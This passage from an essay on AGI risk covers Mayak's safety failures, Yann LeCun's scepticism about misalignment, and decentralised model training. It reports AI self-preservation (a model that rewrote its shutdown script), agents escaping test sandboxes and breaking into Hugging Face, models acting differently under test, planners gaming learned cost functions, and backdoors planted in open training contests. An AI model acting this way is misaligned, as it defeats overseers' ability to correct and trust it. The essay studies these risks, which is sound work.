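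### Mayak, 1945 to 1957

The Soviet plutonium works at Mayak, in the southern Urals, show how one government behaved when it was behind. Construction began in late 1945, a few months after Hiroshima, under Lavrentiy Beria, the former secret police chief who ran the bomb programme. Prisoners did much of the work. The first reactor started in June 1948, and the Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949.

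To save time, the managers skipped or postponed several things:

- **Spare fuel.** When tubes in the reactor corroded in early 1949, there was no uranium for a second load. Staff pulled out tens of thousands of radioactive fuel slugs so that they could use them again, and many took large doses.
- **Waste treatment.** From 1949 the plant poured radioactive waste into the Techa, a small river from which villagers drank.
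- **Limits on exposure.** Average doses in the worst years were about one sievert a year, some fifty times today's usual limit for radiation workers.
- **Warnings.** Nobody told the people downstream what was in the water.

Doctors diagnosed chronic radiation sickness in more than 1,500 workers. About 124,000 people lived along the contaminated rivers, and the authorities eventually moved some 7,500 of them. On 29 September 1957, the cooling failed on a tank of highly radioactive waste. The contents dried out, heated up and exploded, and a plume of fallout spread about 300 kilometres. The authorities moved more than 10,000 people, but most of them waited months or longer. A regional newspaper explained the glow in the sky as northern lights. The Soviet government did not admit to the explosion until 1989.

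Safety practices improved in stages. In late 1951 the plant diverted its most radioactive waste from the river to a small lake, which reduced the harm downstream but left the lake dangerously contaminated. Workers' doses fell steeply during the 1950s. The plant did not begin turning liquid waste into glass, a much safer form, until 1987.

About 95% of the radioactivity that entered the Techa did so in 1950 and 1951, after the first successful Soviet test. The Soviet Union kept hurrying after it had the bomb because the United States already had hundreds. A state that builds its first AGI might also keep hurrying if it still has fewer or weaker systems than its rival.

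Secrecy and a military deadline made the United States careless too, although it was in the lead. Its plutonium works at Hanford contaminated a river and the air. *Plutopia* (2013), Kate Brown's history of the Hanford and Mayak towns, estimates that each plant released at least 200 million curies over four decades. In 1949 Hanford released radioactive iodine on purpose, partly to learn how to detect Soviet plants. Mayak was still worse, because Hanford protected its workers far better. In Britain, another late builder, the Windscale reactor caught fire eleven days after the explosion at Mayak. British secrecy was less complete, and the public benefited. The authorities banned the sale of local milk within days, although the prime minister kept the full accident report secret.

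### How far the comparison goes

Su and Jia (2025), in *跨越核技术类比陷阱*, warn that people comparing AI with nuclear technology can make two mistakes. They can stress that both are disruptive and forget how differently they work, or they can see everything as a contest between two superpowers and leave out everybody else.

The history of the Mayak plutonium plant suggests that a state's duty to protect its population is a weak safeguard when the state can hide the harm, and that a large budget does not improve safety if managers spend it on output. Both lessons apply at least as well to a secret AGI project.

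The physical comparison between plutonium production and AGI is much weaker. Radiation injured people slowly and mostly in one region, and the managers knew in outline what it did to the human body and could learn from each accident. AGI developers have no equally reliable account of what makes a model misaligned, and a serious failure might leave nobody able to correct it. A second country that wanted plutonium also had to build its own reactors, whereas one that obtained an AGI's weights could copy them in an afternoon.

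Mayak is also weaker support for the "Triple Risk" argument than it seems. Soviet officials accepted near-certain harm to prisoners, workers and villagers, but Beria and Stalin were about 1,500 kilometres away in Moscow. An official who risks losing control of a superintelligence also endangers himself and his family, so he might be more careful if he believes the danger is real.

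## Yann LeCun, Meta and developers who think misalignment is not a serious danger

Fear of losing control of an AI can restrain only people who think it might happen. Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist until late 2025, thinks it won't. He shared the 2018 Turing Award, computer science's equivalent of a Nobel Prize, with Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who are both deeply worried about AI. LeCun told Forlini (2026), in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, that he isn't worried "at all" about AI wiping out humanity.

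LeCun accepts the part of the argument about later builders that predicts capable AI and many builders, but he disagrees about how dangerous that would be. In a 2024 interview, Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Yann Lecun*, he said that breakthroughs in AI spread very fast because other people invest in something once they know it is possible. Others reproduced AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program, within three months. LeCun also has no doubt that machines will one day match people in every domain. Unlike people who welcome the replacement of humanity, he expects AI systems to work for us like a staff of research assistants.

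### Intelligence and the wish to dominate

LeCun's oldest argument is that people confuse intelligence with ambition. In *Don't Fear the Terminator*, a 2019 Scientific American article, he and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador wrote that intelligence helps us reach goals but doesn't supply them. They argued that humans seek power because evolution gave social primates an instinct for it, and that AI systems, which never went through natural selection, will lack that instinct unless somebody builds it in. LeCun gives the example of orangutans, which he says are almost as clever as we are but live mostly alone and have little interest in status.

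The best reply is instrumental convergence, the idea that very different goals lead to the same sub-goals, such as staying switched on. Stuart Russell made this argument to LeCun in an online debate soon after the article, using the example of a robot whose only goal is to fetch coffee. Suppose the coffee is worth 1 to the robot, there is a 10% chance that a person will switch it off first, and it can prevent this by disabling the person, which subtracts 0.01. Leaving the person alone is worth 0.9 and disabling them is worth 0.99, so the robot disables them even without a survival instinct.

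LeCun replied that nobody sensible would give a powerful machine such a goal without safety terms. In this example, a penalty of more than 0.09 for disabling people would be enough. But a penalty covers only the harms its designer thought of, and a capable machine would have other ways to stay switched on.

Machines might also acquire human drives without evolving them. Nobody set out to give DeepSeek's V4 Pro a survival instinct, but it often tried to rewrite its shutdown script. It may have been protecting its task, as Russell would predict, or imitating the human writing it learned from. AI systems may also evolve, as developers keep and copy the ones that do well. Three biologists and AI scholars warned of such "Evolvable AI" in the journal *PNAS*. The philosopher Maarten Boudry disputes this in *What Does AI Want?* and thinks AI wants "nothing much".

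LeCun is probably right that intelligence does not bring a desire for status. But a machine without that desire could still be dangerous if it seeks control because control is useful for achieving its goals.

### What present systems lack

LeCun (2024) argued in a lecture at Harvard that AI was far from human ability, pointing out that any 17-year-old can learn to drive in 20 hours and any house cat can plan complex actions. In his view, today's systems lack a model of how the physical world works, a lasting memory, and the ability to plan. In *Learning Abstractions*, LeCun and Manyika (2026) discuss another weakness. Developers improve language models by training them on experts' answers, but this training can never cover every question. A system that seemed brilliant can suddenly look stupid when it meets an unfamiliar one.

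LeCun made a similar case in Seoul in October 2026. *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박* (박, 2026) reports that he said AI is not smart enough to control humanity and that, outside mathematics and software, it only reproduces knowledge people already have.

Those are large exceptions. In November the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge, working with the company's AI, Claude, proved the Riemann hypothesis. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) describes the result as 17 million lines of computer-checked proof. This is consistent with LeCun's theory. He points out that a system can rate its own attempts at proofs or programs because it can check them, whereas most other work needs a human judge.

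But hacking and much of the programming used to build better AI are also easy to check. An attacker, for example, either gets in or doesn't. An AI could therefore be dangerous on a computer network even if it still can't clear a dinner table. OpenAI's agents had already broken into Hugging Face.

The missing abilities are also less reassuring if somebody is about to develop them. In 2024 LeCun told Fridman that human-level AI would take at least a decade and probably much more. But Digital Watch's *Steering the future of AI*, an undated report of a talk, says he thinks it possible within five to ten years. He now runs a company that is trying to develop the missing abilities.

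### The jet-engine comparison

LeCun often compares AI safety to the safety of turbojets. Engineers made turbojets safe by refining their designs for decades, without finding a general principle of engine safety. He says they needed no separate safety group, because a better engine is a safer one. He expects AI to improve gradually too, from the level of a cat or a parrot upwards, with builders adding guardrails and correcting them when they fail. If somebody's AI goes rogue, he thinks other people's well-behaved AIs can stop it. He admits there will be surprises, but calls it ridiculous to think that one slight mistake would kill everyone.

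Aviation did become safe in roughly this way, but it took crashes. Two de Havilland Comets, the first jet airliners, broke up in the air in 1954 and killed 56 people. Investigators recovered wreckage and traced the break-ups to metal fatigue in the pressurised cabin, and other manufacturers learned from the finding. This method works only if failures are visible and somebody is left to investigate them. A misaligned AI might behave well in a test because it is being tested, which an engine cannot do, and a sufficiently bad AI failure would leave nobody to correct the design.

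LeCun argues that weaker systems will fail first, and the incidents of 2026 partly support this. Agents escaped from their tests, but developers found out and nobody died. Such failures are useful warnings only while AI systems are bad at hiding them.

The comparison with jet engines works less well for later AI builders. A new engine manufacturer must show a regulator that its engine can withstand bird strikes and contain a broken fan blade before an airline may use it, but AI companies face no comparable worldwide requirement. LeCun said in Seoul that AI development is safer than building jets if there are proper safety standards, but the argument about later builders concerns people who will not meet those standards.

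LeCun's explanation of the Hugging Face break-in raises the same difficulty. He told Forlini that the agents did exactly what their developers had asked, and that the sandboxes, the sealed environments meant to contain them, were "leaky and horribly designed". He calls such incidents "totally preventable". If he is right, the accident was caused by incompetence instead of misalignment, but there is no reason to expect later builders to be more competent. OpenAI is among the richest and most experienced developers in the world, so if it can't build a decent sandbox, a smaller company will probably do worse.

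### From Meta to AMI Labs

LeCun founded Meta's research laboratory, FAIR, in 2013. FAIR published much of its work and gave away software, including PyTorch, a programming toolkit widely used by AI researchers. Meta also published the weights of its Llama language models. LeCun became the best-known defender of releasing them, although his own research was on a different kind of AI.

LeCun favors open models mainly because he thinks the greatest danger from AI is that a few companies on the American west coast will control what everyone reads and hears. He wants AI systems to be as varied as a free press. He mentions an Indian project to adapt Llama 2 to the country's 22 official languages, and a former colleague's plan to give people in Senegal medical information in their own languages. He isn't worried about terrorists using open models, because he expects the good people to have equal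 or better technology.

The research LeCun cares about most is the joint-embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA. A language model can give every possible next word a probability because the number of words is limited, but nobody can do the same for every possible next frame of a video. JEPA therefore learns a compact description of each scene, leaving out details it cannot predict, such as the motion of individual leaves, and predicts the next description instead of the next picture. One difficulty is that the system can learn to give every scene the same description, which makes its predictions perfect but useless. *GURU* (2026) traces the method from images in 2023 to video in 2024 and to planning the movements of real robots in 2025.

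LeCun left Meta in late 2025 and now chairs AMI Labs, which has $1.03 billion in funding, according to Tech Times' *Yann LeCun World Models Bet* (2026). AMI stands for "advanced machine intelligence", his preferred term because he thinks no intelligence is truly general. In its statement of purpose, which Conffab reproduces, the company promises AI that can predict the results of its own actions, for uses including factories, robots and healthcare. Begeek's *World models* (2026) found that AMI and its rivals had not said exactly what they will sell. AMI has also promised to publish its findings and much of its code, though VKTR notes that OpenAI started with similar ideals and then became less open.

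AMI is small compared with the leading companies. If language models can reach AGI with more computing power and a few improvements, AMI will probably be a minor follower. If LeCun is right about what language models lack, it could be a serious contender, and the safeguards in his designs would then matter a great deal.

### Guardrails in the objective

LeCun wants AI to be safe "by design, not by fine-tuning". His proposed machine plans before it acts. It imagines a sequence of actions, predicts their results with its model of the world, and looks for the sequence with the lowest total cost:

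total cost = failure at the task + penalties for breaking guardrails.

A 2022 paper by LeCun splits the system that calculates a machine's costs into two parts. One part, the "intrinsic cost", is hard-wired, and the machine cannot change it by learning. Meta AI's *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason* gives damage to the machine and breaches of fixed rules of behaviour as examples of what this part measures. The other part, the "critic", learns to predict future costs. This design has an advantage over today's language models, which learn to refuse harmful requests but can fail to do so, because LeCun's planner would have to count the penalties every time it chose an action.

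The safety researcher Steven Byrnes makes the most detailed criticism in *LeCun's "A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence" has an unsolved technical alignment problem*. In his paper, LeCun suggests giving machines pain, hunger and curiosity as built-in drives, which he calls intrinsic costs. Byrnes points out that a robot built to avoid hunger has a reason to secure its own power supply, in case people decide not to recharge it. LeCun argues that machines will lack dangerous drives because nobody will build them in, but some of the drives he proposes could have dangerous effects.

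The paper also suggests that the machine should enjoy human company and praise, and dislike human pain, but it doesn't explain how to program this. Byrnes guesses that people would score video clips for signs of joy or pain, a neural network would learn to predict their scores, and the builder would freeze the network and install it as part of the intrinsic cost. The machine could then score very well by strapping people to beds and keeping them grateful with endless heroin, or by making films that trick the network into giving high scores. A planner that searches hard for low costs will tend to find such mistakes in the network's scoring.

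Byrnes admits that he is filling in details missing from LeCun's sketch, and he thinks the design could work if somebody solved this problem. LeCun agrees that there will be no mathematical proof of safety and expects to correct the guardrails over time. But a machine that minimises its current cost function may have a reason to resist those corrections.

Recent experiments suggest that prediction alone won't make AI agents safe. *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer* (2026) reports that giving an agent's safety checks more predictions from a world model didn't consistently make the agent safer. One kind of check helped with some models and settings, but it needed far more computing and could leave more tasks unfinished. *JEPA-Shield* (2026) concludes that predicting what a camera will see and judging whether a plan breaks a physical limit are separate requirements.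 *GURU* would use a JEPA model in spacecraft and reactors, but only alongside formal checks and a mechanism that refuses to act in unfamiliar conditions. None of these systems is LeCun's full design, so they don't show whether his design would work.

A hard-wired cost also doesn't stop other people from changing it. If AMI publishes the code of a working system, a later builder could delete a guardrail in a text editor.

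### Andreessen and the cost of delay

Marc Andreessen, a venture capitalist whose firm invests in AI companies, shares LeCun's first argument. In his 2023 essay *Why AI Will Save the World*, he wrote that AI is not alive and doesn't want anything, so the idea that it will decide to kill us is a category error. Later that year, in *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, he wrote that any slowing of AI will cost lives, and that preventing an AI that would have saved people is "a form of murder". Members of the online movement effective accelerationism also want faster development.

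LeCun also opposes a slowdown, and he is proud that automatic braking, which uses the kind of neural network he pioneered, has saved lives. But his position doesn't depend on Andreessen's moral claim that delay kills people, because he thinks most precautions against a takeover are unnecessary. A builder who agreed with Andreessen would have a reason to resist even a cheap safety test if it delayed a release.

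A rough calculation shows how much his argument depends on doubting the danger. About 62 million people die each year, or 0.76% of everyone alive. Even if AGI prevented all of those deaths from the day it arrived, a year's delay would save more of the people now alive than would die because of it, provided the delay cut the chance of human extinction by more than 0.76 percentage points. If AGI prevented only a tenth of deaths, a cut of 0.08 points would be enough. The case for speed therefore makes sense to someone who thinks the danger is tiny, as Andreessen does, or who doubts that developers would use the extra year to reduce it. The second position is easier to defend, because a pause during which nobody works on safety may achieve very little.

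### How common disbelief is

Estimates of how many AI researchers dismiss the danger depend heavily on the question. Of three recent surveys, only the one AI Impacts ran in 2023 asked for a probability. It covered 2,778 researchers who had published in leading conferences and journals. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* describes the results and the objections to them. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, asked 111 experts whether they agreed with a list of statements. University College London put an open question to over 4,000 researchers in more than 90 countries, and Karanam, in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, analysed 3,718 of the answers.

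| Survey | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts | How likely is AI to cause human extinction or similarly severe disempowerment? | Half said 5% or more |
| Field | Should technical AI researchers be concerned about catastrophic risks? | 78% agreed |
| Field | Are catastrophic risks from advanced AI generally overstated? | 43% agreed |
| University College London | What worries you most about AI? | 3.4% mentioned existential risk and 4.0% alignment or control |

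One person could contribute to all four results. A researcher could put the chance of extinction at 5%, think mass unemployment is nearly certain, and find newspaper coverage hysterical. She would belong to the worried half in the first survey, tell Field both that researchers should be concerned and that people overstate the risks, and write "jobs" when asked what worries her most. Karanam reasonably infers from the low figure that most AI researchers are not preoccupied with extinction, but they may still think it possible.

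The wording of survey questions can also influence the answers. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined to take part in the AI Impacts survey because many questions were written from the perspective of people who fear extinction. Some required respondents to assume that machines would eventually outperform people at every task. When AI Impacts asked about extinction or disempowerment from AI in general, the median answer was 5%. When it asked other respondents about the same outcomes caused specifically by a loss of human control, the median was 10%, even though the narrower event cannot be more likely than the broader one.

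About two in five researchers may think people exaggerate the danger, but probably far fewer rule it out. Only about one in seven of the people AI Impacts approached took part, and one in ten of those Field approached. All three surveys predate the incidents of 2026, and none sampled the executives who decide how companies build AI.

Field's most widely quoted finding, reported in the paper's abstract, is that only 21% of respondents had heard of instrumental convergence. The detailed results show less ignorance than that. In them, 21% knew the idea at least fairly well, while 63% had never heard of it or had only heard the name. People who knew less about it were more likely to say that catastrophic risks are overstated, but the correlation was weak (−0.23), so familiarity accounts for about 5% of the variation in that opinion.

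Sceptics' ignorance of AI safety may be a result of their opinion, since people who aren't worried have little reason to read about it. The sample also included ten safety researchers, who know the vocabulary because of their jobs and worry far more than everybody else. A group of that size could produce much of the correlation. Field had participants read a short text, either one of three warnings about technology or an ordinary news article, and their opinions barely moved. A five-minute reading is a weak test of education, but the result doesn't support the idea that ignorance is the main cause of scepticism. Ignorance certainly doesn't explain LeCun's view, since he has debated instrumental convergence with Russell.

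### From disbelief to unsafe building

The race model of Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman leaves out disbelief, but it is easy to add. Suppose every team thinks that the chance of disaster is only a fraction k of its true value. When no team knows anyone's capability, the safety level they choose becomes

s = μ/(en) + 1 − 1/k,

or zero if that comes to less than zero, and complete safety if it comes to more than 1. As before, n is the number of teams, e is their enmity and μ is the importance of skill. With two teams, e = 1 and μ = 2, teams that judge the danger correctly (k = 1) choose complete safety. If they underestimate it by a fifth, the safety level falls to 0.75, which means a 25% chance of disaster. If they underestimate it by half, they take no precautions at all.

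This exaggerates the effect, because teams in the model take precautions only to avoid disaster. Real sceptics also want a product that works. Before releasing Llama 2 in 2023, Meta had more than 350 people try to make it misbehave, and trained it to refuse harmful requests. In Field's survey, people who worked in industry were the most likely to call catastrophic risks overstated, but the least likely to call safety work a waste of time. There were only 18 of them, so this is weak evidence.

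Customers notice when a chatbot insults them or a robot breaks a window, so even a company sceptical about misalignment has good reason to prevent both. It has much less reason to check whether a model behaves differently when it detects a test, or to restrict what staff can do with the model before release, because those precautions are worthwhile mainly if misalignment is a real possibility. Meta's first framework for dangerous models, from February 2025, fits this pattern, since it covered cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons but not loss of control. Meta has since produced a fuller framework, though the company's grade in the AI Safety Index is still a D+.

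Belief in the danger doesn't guarantee caution either. Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Sam Altman of OpenAI have both warned about losing control of AI, and both are still building it. Forlini mentions a *Financial Times* report that some staff at the leading laboratories have sought counselling because they fear their work could cause serious harm. Musk's fears did not make xAI careful. Still, belief may make a difference. Anthropic, whose leaders talk about catastrophe more than most, has the index's best grade, and Mistral, whose leaders play the risks down, has its worst, though differences in wealth may explain the gap.

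Disbelief in the danger of misalignment probably has its largest effect on whether a company publishes its model's weights. A company that thinks its model could never become dangerous has little reason to keep them private, and LeCun thinks secrecy would do more harm than publication. Publication also let others undo some of Meta's safety work. In 2023, safety researchers trained away the safeguards of a version of Llama 2 for less than $200. In a discussion with Manyika, LeCun accepts that developers could hold back some research for safety, but says they would slow themselves down.

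If a sceptic released an AGI openly and turned out to be wrong about the danger, other developers could not recall the copies, however cautious they were. The same problem arises whenever any one of several groups can release a system on its own, because the group that most underestimates the danger is likely to release it first.

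## Volunteer communities and decentralised training

When OpenAI announced GPT-3 in 2020, it kept the weights private. A few enthusiasts on a Discord chat server decided to build an open version without a company behind them. Their group, EleutherAI, released three models over the next two years. Stella Biderman, its director, told the US Senate that each was the largest open-source language model when it came out.

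EleutherAI was copying something a leading developer had already shown to be possible. Newer groups are more ambitious and want to train models on computers with many owners in many places, connected by ordinary internet links. If this decentralised training worked at the frontier, a group could build AGI without a data centre, and it might be hard to say who was in charge.

### Borrowed machines

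EleutherAI released its largest GPT-3-style model, GPT-NeoX-20B, in February 2022. It had 20 billion parameters, compared with GPT-3's 175 billion, and EleutherAI trained it on about 400 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). A common rule of thumb is that training takes six arithmetic operations per parameter per token. That gives 48 billion trillion operations for GPT-NeoX-20B, about 15% of what GPT-3 needed.

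Members of the volunteer group EleutherAI start projects on their own initiative, recruit other volunteers and then look for computing power, according to the group's account of how it works, *EleutherAI* (2022). The cloud company CoreWeave lent hardware for the group's attempt to replicate GPT-3. In VentureBeat's *Meet the people trying to replicate and open source OpenAI's GPT-3*, a member explains that CoreWeave would receive only an open model and prominent public thanks in return. The volunteers worked for free, but CoreWeave could have halted the project by taking its machines back.

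Donations still fund the biggest models of this kind. In August 2026, the non-profit Open Athena began training a model with 535 billion parameters, only 23 billion of which are used for any one token. The model is part of its Marin project, which has ten staff, according to David Hall's *Marin 535B-A23B launch note* (2026). Open Athena's *Marin's 535 billion parameter model training run launched* (2026) credits the computing to a foundation named after Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, and his wife. Training on the planned 18 trillion tokens would take about 50 times as much computing as training GPT-NeoX-20B did.

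### How training over the internet works

The companies Prime Intellect, Nous Research and Pluralis, and the Templar project, have tried to pool many people's machines to train AI models. Not everyone involved is a volunteer in the usual sense. Templar pays its participants in cryptocurrency, and Kryś, Sharma and Egan (2025) estimated in *Distributed and Decentralised Training* that startups in the field had raised about $145 million.

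In ordinary training, each group of chips uses its own batch of text to work out how the model's parameters should change, and all the groups combine their results before starting the next step. This exchange is quick inside a data centre, but Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) calculates that at a typical home upload speed, a single exchange for a model the size of DeepSeek's V3 would take eight days, and the whole training run would take 5,000 years.

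Researchers at Google DeepMind published a way round this in 2023, called DiLoCo, in which each site works alone for many steps before it shares anything. Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026), in *Covenant-72B*, describe a more economical version, which Templar used to train a model with 72 billion parameters:

1. Every participant starts with the same copy of the model.
2. Each trains its copy alone for 30 steps on its own share of the text, which takes about 20 minutes.
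3. Each compares its new parameters with the old ones to see how far they have moved.
4. Out of every 4,096 changes, the participant keeps the 64 largest and stores them roughly, with 2 bits each. It saves most of what it left out and adds it to the next round's changes.
5. Participants upload their compressed changes. A program called a validator selects up to 20 of the uploads, and everyone applies the average of those to the shared model before starting again.

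Sending 64 changes out of 4,096 cuts the data by a factor of 64. Each change takes 14 bits (2 for its value and 12 for its position) instead of 32, so the total reduction is a factor of 146. Participants did this only once every 30 steps, so they sent about 4,400 times less data than if they had exchanged everything at every step. They spent 70 seconds of each round waiting, so their chips were busy about 94.5% of the time.

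The copies of the model drift apart while they train separately, so averaging them produces a slightly worse model than training together. Epoch AI cites tests of DiLoCo in which going from one site to eight hurt the model as much as losing a third of the computing. If that trend continued, 10,000 sites would need six times as much computing as one site to produce an equally good model.

Another drawback is that every participant needs enough memory to hold the whole model. Templar expected each one to bring at least eight of Nvidia's B200 chips, and Cruz, in *Orion-100B*, prices a set of eight at about $50 an hour. The published settings imply roughly 80 days of training, which at that price would have cost the participants about $2 million in total. Few homes have a machine like that, although BlockEden.xyz's *Bittensor's SN3 Bets the Network on a Trillion-Parameter Training Run* (2026)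 describes the participants as anonymous people on home internet connections.

Cruz's company, Macrocosmos, instead splits the model so that each machine holds only a few of its layers. A participant then needs one older chip, which costs about $1.25 an hour. But the machines have to pass their intermediate results to one another at every step, which makes the engineering much harder.

### The largest runs

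Covenant-72B, which Templar finished in March 2026, appears to be the largest training run completed over the internet as of late 2026, measured by the amount of computation used. The table estimates computation with the same rule of six operations per parameter per token.

| Run | Date | Parameters | Tokens | Operations (billion trillion) | Participants |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 (Prime Intellect) | November 2024 | 10 billion | 1 trillion | 60 | Up to 14 sites at once |
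| Consilience (Nous Research) | 2025 | 40 billion | 1.2 trillion | 290 | Approved participants only |
| Node0 (Pluralis) | September 2025 | 7.5 billion | 37 billion | 1.6 | Over 1,700 consumer chips |
| Covenant-72B (Templar) | March 2026 | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | 480 | At least 70, about 17 at once |
| Pluralis-8B | May 2026 | 8 billion | 532 billion | 26 | Pluralis supplied 92% of the computing |
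| Orion-100B (Macrocosmos) | Mid-2026 | 100 billion | 1.1 billion | 0.7 | 48 rented chips |

Other projects have used bigger models. Macrocosmos calls Orion-100B the largest run of its kind, but stopped it after two days to save money. By then it had done about a 700th of the computing that went into Covenant-72B. Victor, in *Bittensor This Week*, reports a demonstration of a model with 176 billion parameters on four machines. In May 2026, BlockEden.xyz described plans for a trillion-parameter model on the part of the cryptocurrency network Bittensor where Templar had worked. The model that came out of that part of the network in August had 8.6 billion parameters.

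Node0 is the run closest to the popular picture of volunteers training a model at home. Pluralis trained it on more than 1,700 consumer chips, but it used only about 1/300 as much computing as Covenant-72B. When Pluralis trained a larger model the next year, contributors supplied 8% of the computing, according to its dashboard.

Covenant-72B is about as good as Meta's Llama 2 70B, from 2023. It beat Llama on two of the seven tests that Lidin and colleagues report, after training on a little over half as much text. Clark (2026), in *ImportAI 449*, calls it a model that people would have enjoyed using in 2023 or 2024. It is therefore years behind the frontier, while the best open-weight model from a company is about three months behind.

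### Why the later stages suit it better

Once a model has learned to predict text, developers often improve it by reinforcement learning. The model makes many attempts at a problem, a program scores them, and training makes the better attempts more likely. Pluralis' *RL Post-Training on Macs* notes that generating the attempts often takes up over 90% of the training time. Scattered machines can do this well because they don't have to communicate with one another. Each can use a copy of the model that is a few updates old and send back only its attempts, which are far less data than billions of parameter changes.

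In 2025, Prime Intellect used more than 800 machines in this way to train INTELLECT-2, a model with 32 billion parameters. Generating attempts took four times as much computing as updating the model. But Kryś and colleagues cite tests in which INTELLECT-2 seemed to do worse than the model it started from.

Nous Research reports a more encouraging comparison in *Introducing Hermes 4.3*. It put a 36-billion-parameter model through the later stages of training twice, once in the usual way and once across 24 sites linked by the internet. The internet version did better, but Nous also used a different training algorithm for it, so the better result may have had nothing to do with where the machines were.

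Both groups started from models that companies had published. INTELLECT-2 began as a model from Alibaba, and Hermes 4.3 as one from ByteDance, the owner of TikTok. For a community, building on a published model is a more plausible route to AGI than training from scratch, as long as companies keep publishing strong models. Kryś and colleagues expect decentralised training to matter more if companies stop.

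### What it would take to catch up

Epoch AI estimates that xAI used about 1,000 times as much computing to train Grok 4 (July 2025) as anyone had used to train a model over the internet. The computing used in frontier training runs has been growing about fivefold a year. If that growth has continued, the best models of late 2026 used closer to 10,000 times as much computing as Covenant-72B.

Epoch AI found that internet training, which started from almost nothing, had grown even faster, about 20-fold a year since 2020. It calculated that internet training would catch up with the frontier in five and a half years if both trends held. But from INTELLECT-1 to Covenant-72B, the computing used for training rose eightfold in 16 months, or about fivefold a year, which is no faster than the frontier. If the 20-fold rate had continued, somebody should by now have finished a run using about nine times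 as much computing as Covenant-72B.

The main obstacle is gathering enough computers. Epoch AI thinks engineers could train much larger models by combining known ways of compressing and scheduling updates, though nobody has tested all of them together. It is less hopeful about gathering enough computing power this decade. The largest volunteer project so far, Folding@home, used people's computers to simulate proteins. Training an AI for 100 days at the project's peak speed would take over 40 times as much computation as Covenant-72B used, but only about 4% as much as Grok 4 used. Even this estimate is generous, because Kryś and colleagues warn that speed at simulating proteins does not translate directly into speed at training AI.

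Bitcoin has attracted far more hardware, worth about $30 billion by Epoch AI's estimate. The same money spent on AI chips could pay for a frontier training run. But Bitcoin's miners bought their machines to earn money, and an AI network would need to offer similar earnings to people who can already rent out their chips. The leading companies can also copy any useful technique, and some already train one model across several of their own data centres.

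So a volunteer community is unlikely to be among the first to train an AGI from scratch, but it could do so later if the computing power needed falls far enough.

### Who could stop a run

If some members of such a community came to think the AGI it had trained was misaligned, there might be no one who could order a stop, as an executive could in a company. Nous Research says in *The Next Phase of Psyche* that contracts on a blockchain coordinate its training runs "with no human intermediary". Kryś and colleagues describe a fully decentralised network, in which the machines would check one another's work and replace any that dropped out, so there would be no central server to switch off. They say no training network had reached that point by 2025.

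Real decentralised projects have had people who could intervene. Nous planned to screen the owners of the first computers on its network, according to *ANNOUNCING NOUS PSYCHE ON SOLANA*. Templar's *Checkpoint One* explains that one validator, usually the one with the most money at stake, keeps the saved copies of the model that latecomers need. Whoever ran that validator could have seriously disrupted a training run, and perhaps ended it.

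Covenant AI, the company behind Templar, left Bittensor in April 2026 in a dispute over control of the network. Its founder, Sam Dare, accused Bittensor's co-founder Jacob Steeves of running the network alone while pretending that control was shared, as The Block's *'It is decentralization theatre'* (2026) reports. Dare said Steeves had cut off the company's token income. Steeves replied that he had no power to do that and had only sold some of his own tokens (The Block's *Bittensor co-founder denies suspending subnet emissions after Covenant AI exit* (2026)). He also predicted that Covenant's projects would run "headless". But Templar's old project released a model in August, and the technical report it asks users to cite lists Steeves as first author.

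A person with that much influence could act on a safety concern, but the system doesn't test for safety problems. Templar's validator tested whether each upload made the model better at predicting text, and checked for cheating. The August model, Teutonic-I, came from a simpler contest in which participants trained the current best model however they liked, and any version that predicted text clearly better replaced it. dendriteholdings' *Teutonic-I 10B* reports 203 replacements in 70 days, does not name the datasets used for judging, and states that "no safety alignment is documented". The model is too weak for this to matter much. In a similar contest for a much stronger model, a participant could plant a hidden behaviour and still win, as long as the model predicted text well.

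Token payments also give people a reason not to pause. Bittensor's token lost 15% of its value within two hours of Covenant AI's announcement. Token holders could expect to lose money if somebody halted a prominent training run over safety, and participants earn nothing while they pause. BlockEden.xyz, which sells services to blockchain developers, thought the trillion-parameter plan was timed to impress regulators who were considering an investment fund based on the token. If so, a group without an owner can be under as much pressure to move quickly as a company.

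Some groups also favour openness on principle. Nous advertises Hermes 4.3 as the best of the popular models on a test that rewards answering instead of refusing. EleutherAI argued more carefully in *Why Release a Large Language Model*. It expected the most dangerous 1% of bad actors to do over 99% of the damage and thought the well-funded ones would get such models anyway, so it was better to let everyone else study the technology. This is a fair argument about deliberate misuse, but it doesn't cover accidents by well-meaning people who could not have built the model themselves.

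EleutherAI also had safety reasons for its work. According to a comment in *How harmful are improvements in AI poll*, the group held that its models were so far behind the frontier that they hardly brought AGI closer, and that alignment researchers needed large models to experiment on. The first argument would not apply to a community that had caught up. Connor Leahy, a co-founder, has said that the group delayed or withheld some discoveries because they might be dangerous. EleutherAI now works on safeguards that survive retraining. Open-weight models are so hard to secure because retraining can remove their safeguards. A community without an owner can evidently make cautious decisions if its central members care about doing so.

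Outsiders can also see much more of this work than of a company's. Marin publishes its code, data plans and predicted results while the model is still training, so a critic could object months before release. A government could object too, but might have trouble enforcing its objection. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues sets a limit equivalent to 16 H100 chips. Eight B200s, which have about the rated speed of 18 H100s, would be just over that limit, but a participant who holds only a slice of a model on one chip would be well under it.

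Finally, participants can leave. The Covenant-72B team had to lengthen its training schedule when fewer people than expected joined, so a walkout would slow a project down. But Templar was designed to cope with departures. On average, about 24 participants submitted work and the validator used the work of 17, which left others ready to fill a gap. When Covenant AI itself left, the remaining participants restarted all three of its projects from the published code, according to BlockEden.xyz.

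## Individuals and small teams with cheap computing and open models

A person who builds AI alone doesn't have to keep other participants involved, but he can't use their chips either. He can train a small model himself or start from one that a company has already trained. Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, has shown how capable a model someone can train on a hobbyist's budget.

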